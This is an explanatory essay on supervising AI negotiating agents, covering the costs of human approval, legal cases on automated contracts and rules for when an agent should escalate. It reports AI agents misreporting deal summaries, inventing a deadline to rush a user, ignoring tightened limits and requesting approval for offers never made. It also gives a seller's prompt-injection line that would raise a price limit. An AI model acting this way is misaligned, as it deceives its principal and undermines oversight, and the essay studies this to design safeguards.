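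The published figures only partly support this explanation. Players sent most of the adviser's suggestions unchanged, and their edits reduced the size of a trade by an average of just over half a chip. Trades made with the adviser's help were worth almost as much as the delegate's (3.20 points each, compared with 3.29) and were nearly as numerous. The gap was larger for trades that people proposed without AI help. These were worth 3.11 points each in games with the delegate and 2.68 in games with the adviser, and the delegate games had more of them. These trades account for nearly nine-tenths of the difference in total gain between the two kinds of game.

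The delegate's bolder offers may have improved the trades available to everyone, as Zhu and colleagues suggest. Better players may also have chosen to bargain for themselves when the only alternative was to give up control completely. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because players chose when to use the AI.

The time limit also put the adviser at a disadvantage. Players had only 60 seconds for each proposal, and Gemini took more than ten seconds to reply, which left less time to read and improve its suggestion. Players who used the delegate had nothing left to do. A company approving a supply contract would not normally face such a deadline, although a person who approves hundreds of purchases a day might have even less time for each.

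### An offer is easier to refuse than an agreement

A player who rejected the adviser's suggestion could write another offer, because the other players had not seen the suggestion. Players could also change one part of a proposal without rejecting the rest, which most ratifiers cannot do. A director who rejects a finished contract may lose it altogether. The adviser experiment is therefore better evidence about supervising an agent during the talks than about ratification.

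The result does not show that players with the delegate had more control, either, because players can gain more without deciding more of the terms themselves. Human players in the earlier study tended to favour equal swaps, such as one chip for one chip, even when unequal trades would have paid more. A player who changes a bold trade to a fairer one may therefore earn less while having more say in the terms.

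The opposite reading is also plausible. The bonus gave players a clear reason to want the highest gain, so a player who made a good offer worse may have been failing to get what she wanted. To tell which reading is right, the researchers would have had to ask why players made each change, but their survey asked only which kind of help players generally preferred.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise they call a veto window, in which the agent prepares an offer, holds it for a fixed time and sends it unless the user objects. This takes less of the user's attention than approving every offer, but it treats silence as consent, so an offer can go out while the user is away and hasn't seen it.

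The agent must also have no control over how long the user has to object. In one of Pan and colleagues' transcripts, an agent told its user that it would finalise a deal unless the user objected within two minutes. The game had no such limit, and 36 of the 40 permitted moves remained. Separate software would have to set the deadline and show it to the user, or an agent could use the veto window to rush her into agreeing.

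### When approval is worth the effort

Suppose the pump company's AI buyer places 1,000 small orders for spare parts. A good order leaves the company $10 better off than no order, and a bad one leaves it $100 worse off. 95% of the orders are good. An employee spends about a dollar's worth of time reading each order and wrongly refuses 5% of the good ones.

Whether this is worth doing depends largely on how many of the 50 bad orders she catches. If she catches half, she saves the company $2,500. Her mistaken refusals cost $475 and her time costs $1,000, so the company gains $1,025. If she catches only a fifth, she saves $1,000 and the company has a net loss of $475.

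The general rule uses six quantities:

- *p*, the share of deals that are good;
- *G*, the gain from a good deal;
- *L*, the loss from a bad deal;
- *d*, the share of bad deals the approver detects;
- *f*, the share of good deals she wrongly refuses;
- *c*, the cost of reviewing one deal.

Without approval, the average deal is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. With approval, it is worth *p*(1 − *f*)*G* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*. Subtracting the first from the second shows that approval pays if

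(1 − *p*)*dL* > *pfG* + *c*

The left side is the loss she prevents on an average deal, and the right side is the gain she throws away by mistake plus the cost of her time. In the example, the right side is 1.475, while the left side is 2.5 when *d* is 0.5 and 1.0 when *d* is 0.2. She has to catch about 30% of the bad orders to break even.

Neither experiment measured *d* or *f*. Estimating them from Pan and colleagues' games would require knowing which deals users refused and what those deals were worth. But the misreporting rates from those games can be used to calculate roughly how much a dishonest summary might matter. Suppose the employee catches half of the bad orders when the summary is accurate and none when it is false. If 13% of summaries are false, she catches 43.5% of bad orders overall, and approval is still worthwhile. If 46% are false, as with the worst model in the test, she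 catches 27%, and approval is no longer worthwhile.

This calculation assumes that false summaries are equally common for good and bad orders. The experiment partly supports this, because misreporting had almost no correlation with payouts. The calculation also assumes that every false statement hides the problem, which is too pessimistic. An agent might misstate the seller's previous offer but still report the price accurately. The company could also have its software attach the terms directly from the contract, which would expose false prices.

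Blocking bad orders before they reach the employee can make her review less worthwhile. If a price limit in code stops half of the bad orders, only 25 are left among the 975 she reads. Catching half of those saves $1,250, but her time and mistaken refusals cost $1,450. She would need to catch 58% of them to break even, and they may be harder to spot because the obvious ones are gone.

Review is easier to justify for larger contracts. If a bad contract would cost $1,000 and a careful review costs $10, the employee needs to catch only 21% of the bad ones for the review to be worthwhile. The company might do better to have her read a few large contracts closely than approve every order for a box of screws.

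The rule leaves out some benefits. It treats a refused deal as lost, although the agent may be able to return with a better one, as it could in Pan and colleagues' games. The loss from mistaken refusals would then be smaller than *pfG*. The rule also leaves out any effect of the prospect of approval on the agent's behaviour, and what the employee learns from reading the contracts.

Having an employee approve small orders is harder to justify when the agent is more reliable. If 99% of the orders are good, reviewing 1,000 of them costs the company $1,495 in the employee's time and mistaken refusals, and would prevent only $1,000 of losses even if she caught every bad order.

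## What happens when something unforeseen comes up

The pump company could work out whether to check its spare-parts orders because it knew roughly what a bad order looked like. An *unforeseen contingency* is a situation the principal did not consider when it wrote the mandate or set up the approval procedure. Mandates and ratification fail in different ways when such a situation arises. The table gives an invented example of each failure, based on the purchase of bearings, and a real case.

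| What goes wrong | Bearings example | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| The mandate is silent | The seller offers a discount for a share in the company's new pump design | Investment protection in the EU's talks with Canada, 2009–2011 |
| The agent obeys the mandate but defeats its purpose | The buyer pays $3.90 for bearings that wear out in a month | Automatic cryptocurrency purchases, 2017 |
| The mandate forbids what the principal would now want | The factory is about to stop, and the only quick delivery costs $4.05 | Noble deputies in France, 1789 |
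| The ratifier misjudges the terms | The director does not realise that a new coating fails in salt water | A racehorse trainer's oats, 1871 |
| The ratifier learns of the terms too late | The director first hears of a warranty exclusion when the seller considers the talks over | The investment chapter of the Canadian agreement, 2014–2016 |
| Later events upset an approved deal | The company's main customer goes bankrupt a week after the director signs | Rooms hired for a coronation, 1902 |

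### Trading software that followed its rules

In April 2017, two customers of a cryptocurrency exchange bought ether, a digital currency, at about 250 times the market price, although nobody had decided to make the purchases (*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020).

Quoine ran the exchange and also traded on it, to make sure that customers always had someone to deal with. Its trading software took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the necessary changes to this software, which could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing new orders for ether. The orders already on the exchange gradually ran out. On 19 April the following happened without human involvement:

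1. The exchange's software calculated from the few remaining orders that two customers, who had borrowed ether from Quoine, might be unable to repay it.
2. It placed orders on their behalf to buy ether at the best available price and close out the loans.
3. A trading firm called B2C2 had software that normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. Since there were now too few, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04.
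4. The exchange matched the two sets of orders. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoins. At the market rate it would have received about 12.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and reversed the payments. B2C2 sued.

The programs had run as written. An instruction to buy at the best available price is sensible while many sellers compete, but here it led the exchange to accept B2C2's fallback price because almost nobody else was selling. A hard limit, such as a block on any forced purchase at more than twice the last price, could have prevented this. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had at least considered an empty market. He added the fallback price mainly to keep his software running, and had already lowered it from a very high figure to 50 bitcoins and then to 10.

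A completed order was "irreversible" under the exchange's terms. Quoine relied on a risk statement it had posted on its website the month before, in which it claimed a right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The judges found that nothing in the contract gave Quoine that right.

Quoine also argued that the customers had made a mistake that invalidated the trades. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably. These rules are hard to apply when two programs make the contract, because no person at either firm knows about the contract when it is made.

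The trial judge looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the code. On appeal, the majority also considered what he knew up to the moment of the contract, because otherwise a firm could discover an error, leave its program running to exploit it, and then point out that the programmer had known nothing about it when he wrote the code. The majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that.

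Boonen passed this test because he had thought it unlikely that anyone would accept the fallback price, had not considered customers with loans, and learned of the fault only after the trades. The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work, but had not been mistaken about a term of the contract. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2, but B2C2 could claim only damages, not the bitcoins, which had risen sharply in price.

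Jonathan Mance, one of the five judges on the Singapore Court of Appeal, dissented. He would have allowed a court to set aside a contract if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would see that there had been a fundamental error. The majority replied that the traders had chosen to contract through software and had not bargained for a right to review or confirm the results, and it refused to give them that right afterwards.

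The majority's test is harder to apply to AI negotiators built on language models. The judges relied on B2C2's program always producing the same output from the same input, which made Boonen's intentions a good guide to what it would do. A language model can answer the same message in different ways, and its developer has usually never heard of the contract. But what the company running the model learns before the contract is made still matters. A company that notices its AI buyer exploiting a seller's obvious error and lets it continue could not safely claim ignorance.

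### When the other side should have suspected something

UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting offers governments an optional rule for such cases, Article 8. It prevents the other side from relying on what an automated system did if two conditions are met:

- the party responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the other side knew, or should have known, that this party did not expect it.

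UNCITRAL's guide treats Article 8 as an exception to the principle that a business carries the risk of whatever its system produces. The exception covers programming errors, outside interference and systems that worked exactly as designed, but not a person's typing mistake. A business could use the exception to deny that a contract exists or to remove a particular term.

If the pump company's AI buyer orders 100,000 bearings instead of 10,000, a seller that has supplied 10,000 a year for a decade should suspect something is wrong, so Article 8 would probably protect the company. If the AI buyer instead agrees to $4.20 under a secret ceiling of $4.00, the seller has no reason to think the price would surprise the company. The rule therefore helps when a deal is far out of the ordinary, but hardly at all with ordinary breaches of a mandate.

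Article 8 might not have changed the result in Singapore. The two customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price, but nobody at B2C2 was watching the trades, so a court would have to decide whether B2C2 "should have known" what a person looking at the screen would have seen. Parties can also agree to exclude Article 8, and B2C2 could have argued that the parties did this by accepting that completed orders were irreversible.

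UNCITRAL considered adding a separate rule for establishing a party's state of mind when software acts for it. One suggestion was to look at how the party had designed the system and the circumstances in which the party had used it. The drafters left the question to judges, so a country that adopts the Model Law could still follow either the majority or Mance.

### Deputies with outdated orders

In 1789 Louis XVI of France, who was running out of money, summoned the Estates General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners. Electors in each district gave their deputies written instructions. Many noble deputies had orders to insist that the three groups vote separately, with one vote per group, which would let the clergy and nobility outvote the commoners, known as the Third Estate.

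The Marquis de Lafayette was among them. In May, Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, warned him that his instructions were against the Third Estate, which he supported on principle.

On 17 June the Third Estate declared itself the National Assembly and claimed to act for the whole nation. Nobles whose instructions barred them from deliberating with the other estates could obey and have no part in the Assembly's decisions, or join it and break their word. On 23 June the king annulled all such instructions. He left deputies who had sworn an oath to their electors to judge whether joining would break the letter or spirit of that oath. Those who still felt bound could ask their electors for new powers, but they could only give advice until the answer came.

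The National Assembly did not wait for the answers. Talleyrand, then bishop of Autun, proposed declaring binding instructions void, but on 8 July the Assembly decided it had no need to debate the matter, because absent or protesting deputies could not suspend its work. The constitution of 1791 banned binding instructions to deputies.

The king, the Assembly and the electors all had some claim to release the deputies, but only the electors had given the instructions. The instructions had probably not simply become obsolete, either. People had argued about separate voting all winter, and many nobles had written their instructions with this quarrel in mind. They had not foreseen an assembly that would go ahead without them. Agents who say events have overtaken their instructions may be right, but they may also be looking for a way out of instructions they never liked.

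### An amended mandate and a rewritten chapter

The directives that the Council gave the Commission in April 2009 for trade talks with Canada did not cover investor protection. That December, the Treaty of Lisbon gave the EU power over foreign direct investment, and in September 2011 the Council added investor protection to the mandate. The Commission now had to seek a procedure that let foreign investors bring claims against governments before arbitrators.

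The gap in the instructions did little harm because it was easy to see, the talks had years left, and the Council could fill it itself. Kuijper explains that once talks are open, the Council can change its directives even if the Commission has not asked it to.

The new instructions caused more trouble than the gap had. In June 2011, three months before the Council acted, the European Parliament had said that ordinary courts and dispute settlement between governments would be enough, because both sides had highly developed legal systems. The negotiators followed the mandate and included investor arbitration in the agreement, which the two sides announced as complete in September 2014. By then, a plan to include investor arbitration in an agreement with the United States had made it deeply unpopular. A public consultation by the Commission drew almost 150,000 replies, most of them hostile.

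In February 2016 the EU and Canada published a revised investment chapter, which replaced arbitrators chosen for each dispute with a standing tribunal of 15 members and a right of appeal. They made the change during the legal review of the text, which normally deals with errors and wording. According to Kuijper, the new procedures largely followed a draft that the EU had prepared for its talks with the United States.

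Ratifiers who learn of a problem after talks close can sometimes still get it fixed, but only if the other side agrees to change the text. Canada could have insisted on the 2014 text, but it wanted an agreement that would pass the votes in Europe, and Kuijper describes its negotiators as very forthcoming. The objection was not entirely unforeseen, since the Parliament had raised it while the Council could still have written a different mandate.

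The 2011 amendment also strengthened the case for letting national and regional parliaments, including Wallonia's, vote on the Canadian agreement. The governments had added investor arbitration and some kinds of investment to the mandate, and in 2017 the Court of Justice found, in an opinion on an agreement with Singapore, that such matters fell outside the EU's exclusive trade powers. Kuijper thinks the EU could still have concluded the Canadian agreement on its own. For future agreements, he suggests that the Commission withdraw its request to open talks if the governments insist on adding subjects within national powers.

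### Mistakes an approver has to live with

A person can inspect something before approving it and still misunderstand it. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case of 1871 that the Singapore judges discussed, a farmer gave a racehorse trainer's manager a sample of oats. The trainer agreed to buy the oats but later refused them because they were new and he had wanted old ones. The appeal judges ordered a new trial, but said that a buyer who misjudges the goods is normally bound, even if the seller notices the mistake and keeps quiet. The trainer could escape the contract if the farmer had promised old oats, or had known that the trainer believed old oats were part of the bargain.

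A more recent English case concerned a claim over delays in unloading a ship. One side's employee thought the unloading had finished on 13 October 2006 rather than 24 October, and so settled for too little. The other side's employee had noticed the error and said nothing. In 2008 a court held that the settlement was binding, because the wrong date was only a reason for agreeing to it and not one of its terms.

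The pump company's director would be in the same position if she approved a bearing without realising that its coating could not withstand salt water. Ratification lets her refuse an unfamiliar term, but only if she recognises that it is unfamiliar. If she only suspects that it is, she can ask the seller to state in the contract that the bearings will work in salt water. The seller would then be in breach of contract if they did not.

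Reading an agreement before approving it cannot reveal events that happen afterwards. In June 1902 a Mr Henry agreed to pay £75 to use rooms in Pall Mall, London, on the two days when Edward VII's coronation processions were due to pass. The king fell ill and the processions did not take place. In *Krell v Henry* (1903), the Court of Appeal released Henry from the £50 he still owed, because both sides had treated the processions as the foundation of the contract.

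Courts seldom go this far. In a case from the same summer, a man hired a steamboat to watch the king review the fleet and cruise around the ships. The review was cancelled when the king fell ill, but the fleet was still there, and the court held the man to his contract. A buyer whose main customer goes bankrupt will usually still have to pay for the bearings. She can protect herself only by negotiating a right to cancel before she signs.

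### Who decides what nobody wrote down

Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it does not settle what happens in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete. People cannot think of everything, a clause for an unlikely event may not be worth negotiating, and some clauses would be useless because no court could check the facts they depend on.

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that someone must hold the *residual right of control*, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. In their theory, the asset's owner holds this right, and it affects what people do long before anything unexpected happens.

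Suppose the pump company could spend $60,000 designing a pump that would earn it $100,000 but needs bearings with a special coating. Its supply contract does not mention coatings. Once the company has paid for the design, the manufacturer can demand half of the $100,000 for agreeing to change its production. The company would then lose $10,000, so it never designs the pump, even though the project would have created $40,000 of value. If the company owned the bearing factory, it could order the coating. But the factory's manager would then have less reason to invest in improvements, because the company could take the benefit.

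Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this theory to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compare the goal a designer gives an AI system to an incomplete contract, because it nearly always leaves out things the designer cares about. In one of their examples, a robot has to carry boxes across a room with a vase in its path. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over, whereas a human worker given the same instruction will walk around it, even though the worker's contract doesn't mention the vase.

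The worker can do this because law and custom fill the gaps in her instructions. She knows roughly what her employer, or a court, would say about a broken vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that more careful drafting will not be enough and that AI systems will need to fill gaps as people do, by drawing on the norms around them. But a worker also walks around the vase because she might lose her job, and an AI system may have nothing similar to lose. It might also know a norm and still fail to follow it.

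A buyer with authority to sign decides whatever the mandate leaves open. Under ratification, the director decides, but she can only accept or refuse the whole agreement. Escalation lets her settle one open question while the negotiators can still change the other terms.

The usual reason for giving an agent residual control, the right to decide what its mandate doesn't cover, is that people work harder when they keep some of the benefit. This reason is weak for an AI buyer, which keeps none. The main arguments for letting it decide these matters itself are that it works faster than its principal and knows the state of the talks.

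A company could reverse the rule and require its AI buyer to check back about anything the mandate does not cover. The AP2 payment specification treats unrecognised constraints in a similar way. But every contract contains details that no mandate mentions, such as the invoice format, so an AI buyer that applied the rule strictly would have to check back on every contract. The company therefore has to specify which gaps the buyer should raise.

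### When the agent should ask

Suppose an AI buyer thinks there is a probability *q* that the company would welcome a particular deal. The deal brings a gain of *G* if the company does welcome it and a loss of *L* if not, and asking costs *c* in time and attention. Signing without asking is worth *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L* on average, and walking away is worth nothing. If the company always answers correctly, asking is worth *qG* − *c*. Asking is therefore the best choice when

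*c*/*G* < *q* < 1 − *c*/*L*

With *G* = $2,000, *L* = $1,000 and *c* = $50, the AI buyer should ask unless it is at least 95% sure of a yes or at least 97.5% sure of a no. For a box of screws, with *G* = $10, *L* = $20 and *c* = $5, it should ask only if the probability of a yes is between 50% and 75%.

Delay narrows the range of confidence levels at which an AI buyer should ask before signing. If there is a 20% chance that the seller will withdraw the larger offer while the buyer waits for an answer, the buyer should sign without asking once it is about 68% sure the answer would be yes.

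At a hard limit the agent is not allowed to sign, so it has to either ask or walk away. It should ask whenever *q* is greater than *c*/*G*, which is only 2.5% for the larger deal. Being able to ask therefore removes much of the harm that a ceiling does in unusual cases. In the maintenance model, where a ceiling of 90 hours left a machine 60 hours short, the engineer could have reported the fault and requested a higher limit.

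The formula has an obvious weakness. An agent that has overlooked something will be confident, and will not ask. Quoine's programs had no doubts about the price of ether. Some triggers should therefore be independent of the agent's confidence, and ordinary software can check several of them:

- a price or quantity far outside the range of earlier contracts;
- missing or outdated information, such as prices from another exchange that have stopped arriving;
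- a clause that does not match any type in the company's standard contract;
- a commitment that lasts longer than the order itself.

A check on either of the first two triggers could have stopped the trades on Quoine's exchange. Other triggers, such as news that changes what the company would lose without a deal, require judgment.

In *GAIA*, Zhao and Li (2025) propose a procedure for AI agents that negotiate between businesses. The agent must return to its principal if it approaches or crosses a limit, something stays unclear, or a safety problem arises. In one example, the agent may discuss prices between $50,000 and $60,000 and must escalate when the supplier asks for $62,000. Software also checks every draft message for binding promises before the other side sees it. If company policy is to pay after 60 days and the agent drafts an agreement to pay after 30, the message goes to the principal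 instead.

The procedure also stops an agent from bargaining before it has enough information. The company lists the facts the agent needs, and the agent calculates what share of them it has. When hiring someone, for instance, an agent that has four of the six required facts (67%) must ask another question because the minimum is 70%.

This prevents hasty offers but does less for unforeseen events, because a fact nobody thought of will not be on the list. By design, the score never falls, so a fact still counts after it has stopped being true. If the candidate moves to another time zone, the list can still be complete even though its information is wrong. Zhao and Li let the agent return to gathering facts when a supervising program has low confidence, but this helps only if that program detects the change. They illustrate the procedure with worked examples and leave testing to future research.

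Escalation can also reveal the limits of an agent's mandate. If an AI buyer accepts every other change immediately but has to consult someone about a price of $4.05, the seller will guess that the ceiling is close to $4.00. The buyer can hide this by not saying why it needs time, or by sometimes pausing at lower prices too.

Too many questions also tire whoever answers them, and Yan's experiment gave reason to doubt that a routine approval means much. A company could have the agent ask only about contracts where *G* and *L* are large, and use a fixed rule to accept or refuse small surprises.

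### Who may change the instructions

Answering an agent's question may amend its mandate, so the company has to decide who can answer. In EU trade talks, only the Council can amend the mandate. A company might let its purchasing director raise a ceiling by up to 5% and require the finance director's approval for anything more. It makes sense to let more people tighten a limit than loosen it, since a mistaken refusal usually does less harm than a mistaken contract, though not if the factory is about to stop for lack of bearings.

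An AI negotiator also has to receive new instructions through a channel that the other side cannot use. Otherwise a seller could use prompt injection to raise the price limit, for example by writing that "head office has approved $4.50". The company can prevent this by storing the limit in software that only named employees can change.

Permissions also have to expire. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* distinguishes an agent's memory of a conversation from lasting authority to act. An agent may remember that the director accepted $4.10 last week but not have permission to pay that price today. Limiting each exception to one supplier and giving it an expiry date would keep one urgent purchase from raising the price of later ones.

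The company also has to decide what the agent should do if nobody answers. Diplomats in this position can sign a treaty *ad referendum*, which binds the state only if it later confirms the signature. An AI buyer could similarly accept an unusual offer "subject to written approval by Friday". The seller would know that the contract is not yet final, and the company would keep a chance of getting it. If the seller refuses to wait, the agent would have to walk away unless the company has told it otherwise.

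### Do AI agents notice that they should ask?

Liu's benchmark comes closest to testing this. Each agent could put private questions to a simulated principal, who always answered correctly, and each question used only one of the agent's ten turns. Every model sometimes went ahead when it should have asked. Some agents also kept to an old limit after the principal had tightened it, which suggests they had not taken in the change.

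Agents also sometimes requested approval for an amount that the other side had not offered. One model did this in 27% of negotiations, and the others did it in at most 7%. Some of these requests may have concerned an offer that the agent planned to make, but a principal who answers such a request may still think she is approving an available deal.

A program with fixed rules, which asked before accepting any offer that needed approval, showed that the task was feasible. It reached the right outcome without a breach of duty in 92% of negotiations, compared with 75% for the best language model. Liu wrote the program with some knowledge of how the benchmark worked, so its score is better treated as a rough upper limit than as a fair comparison with the models.

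Even a perfect score would not show that an agent can recognise an unforeseen contingency. The mandate's two thresholds were in the prompt, so the agent only had to compare an offer with them. The principal announced its new limit, so the agent did not have to discover that anything had changed. The principal only ever tightened its mandate, which leaves open whether agents would ask it to raise a limit when a better deal lay beyond it. Liu reports that agents "escalated" in 56% of the negotiations where an institution refused to move, but by this Liu means that they took the complaint to someone more senior on the other side.

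In Project Deal, an agent bought its principal a second snowboard. The purchase crossed no limit, so a rule about limits would not have prompted the agent to ask first. The agent would have had to realise that it did not know whether its principal already owned a snowboard.

None of these experiments measures this ability well. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, which covers research published up to August 2026, finds a similar gap for AI agents in general. The growing range of actions they can take is better documented than their ability to stay within their authority or recover from errors. The review also notes that an agent that sometimes completes a task can be much less reliable when it has to succeed every time. This matters for escalation because an agent that asks for instructions in nine out of ten unusual cases may sign a ruinous contract in the tenth.

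A better test would introduce events that the mandate does not mention, such as a product recall or a sudden collapse in the market price, without telling the agent that they matter. It would also include harmless surprises and penalize the agent for each question. Zhao and Li suggest measuring how often agents escalate, but that figure is hard to interpret alone, since an agent that asked about everything would score 100%. The test would have to count both the necessary questions an agent failed to ask and the unnecessary ones it asked.
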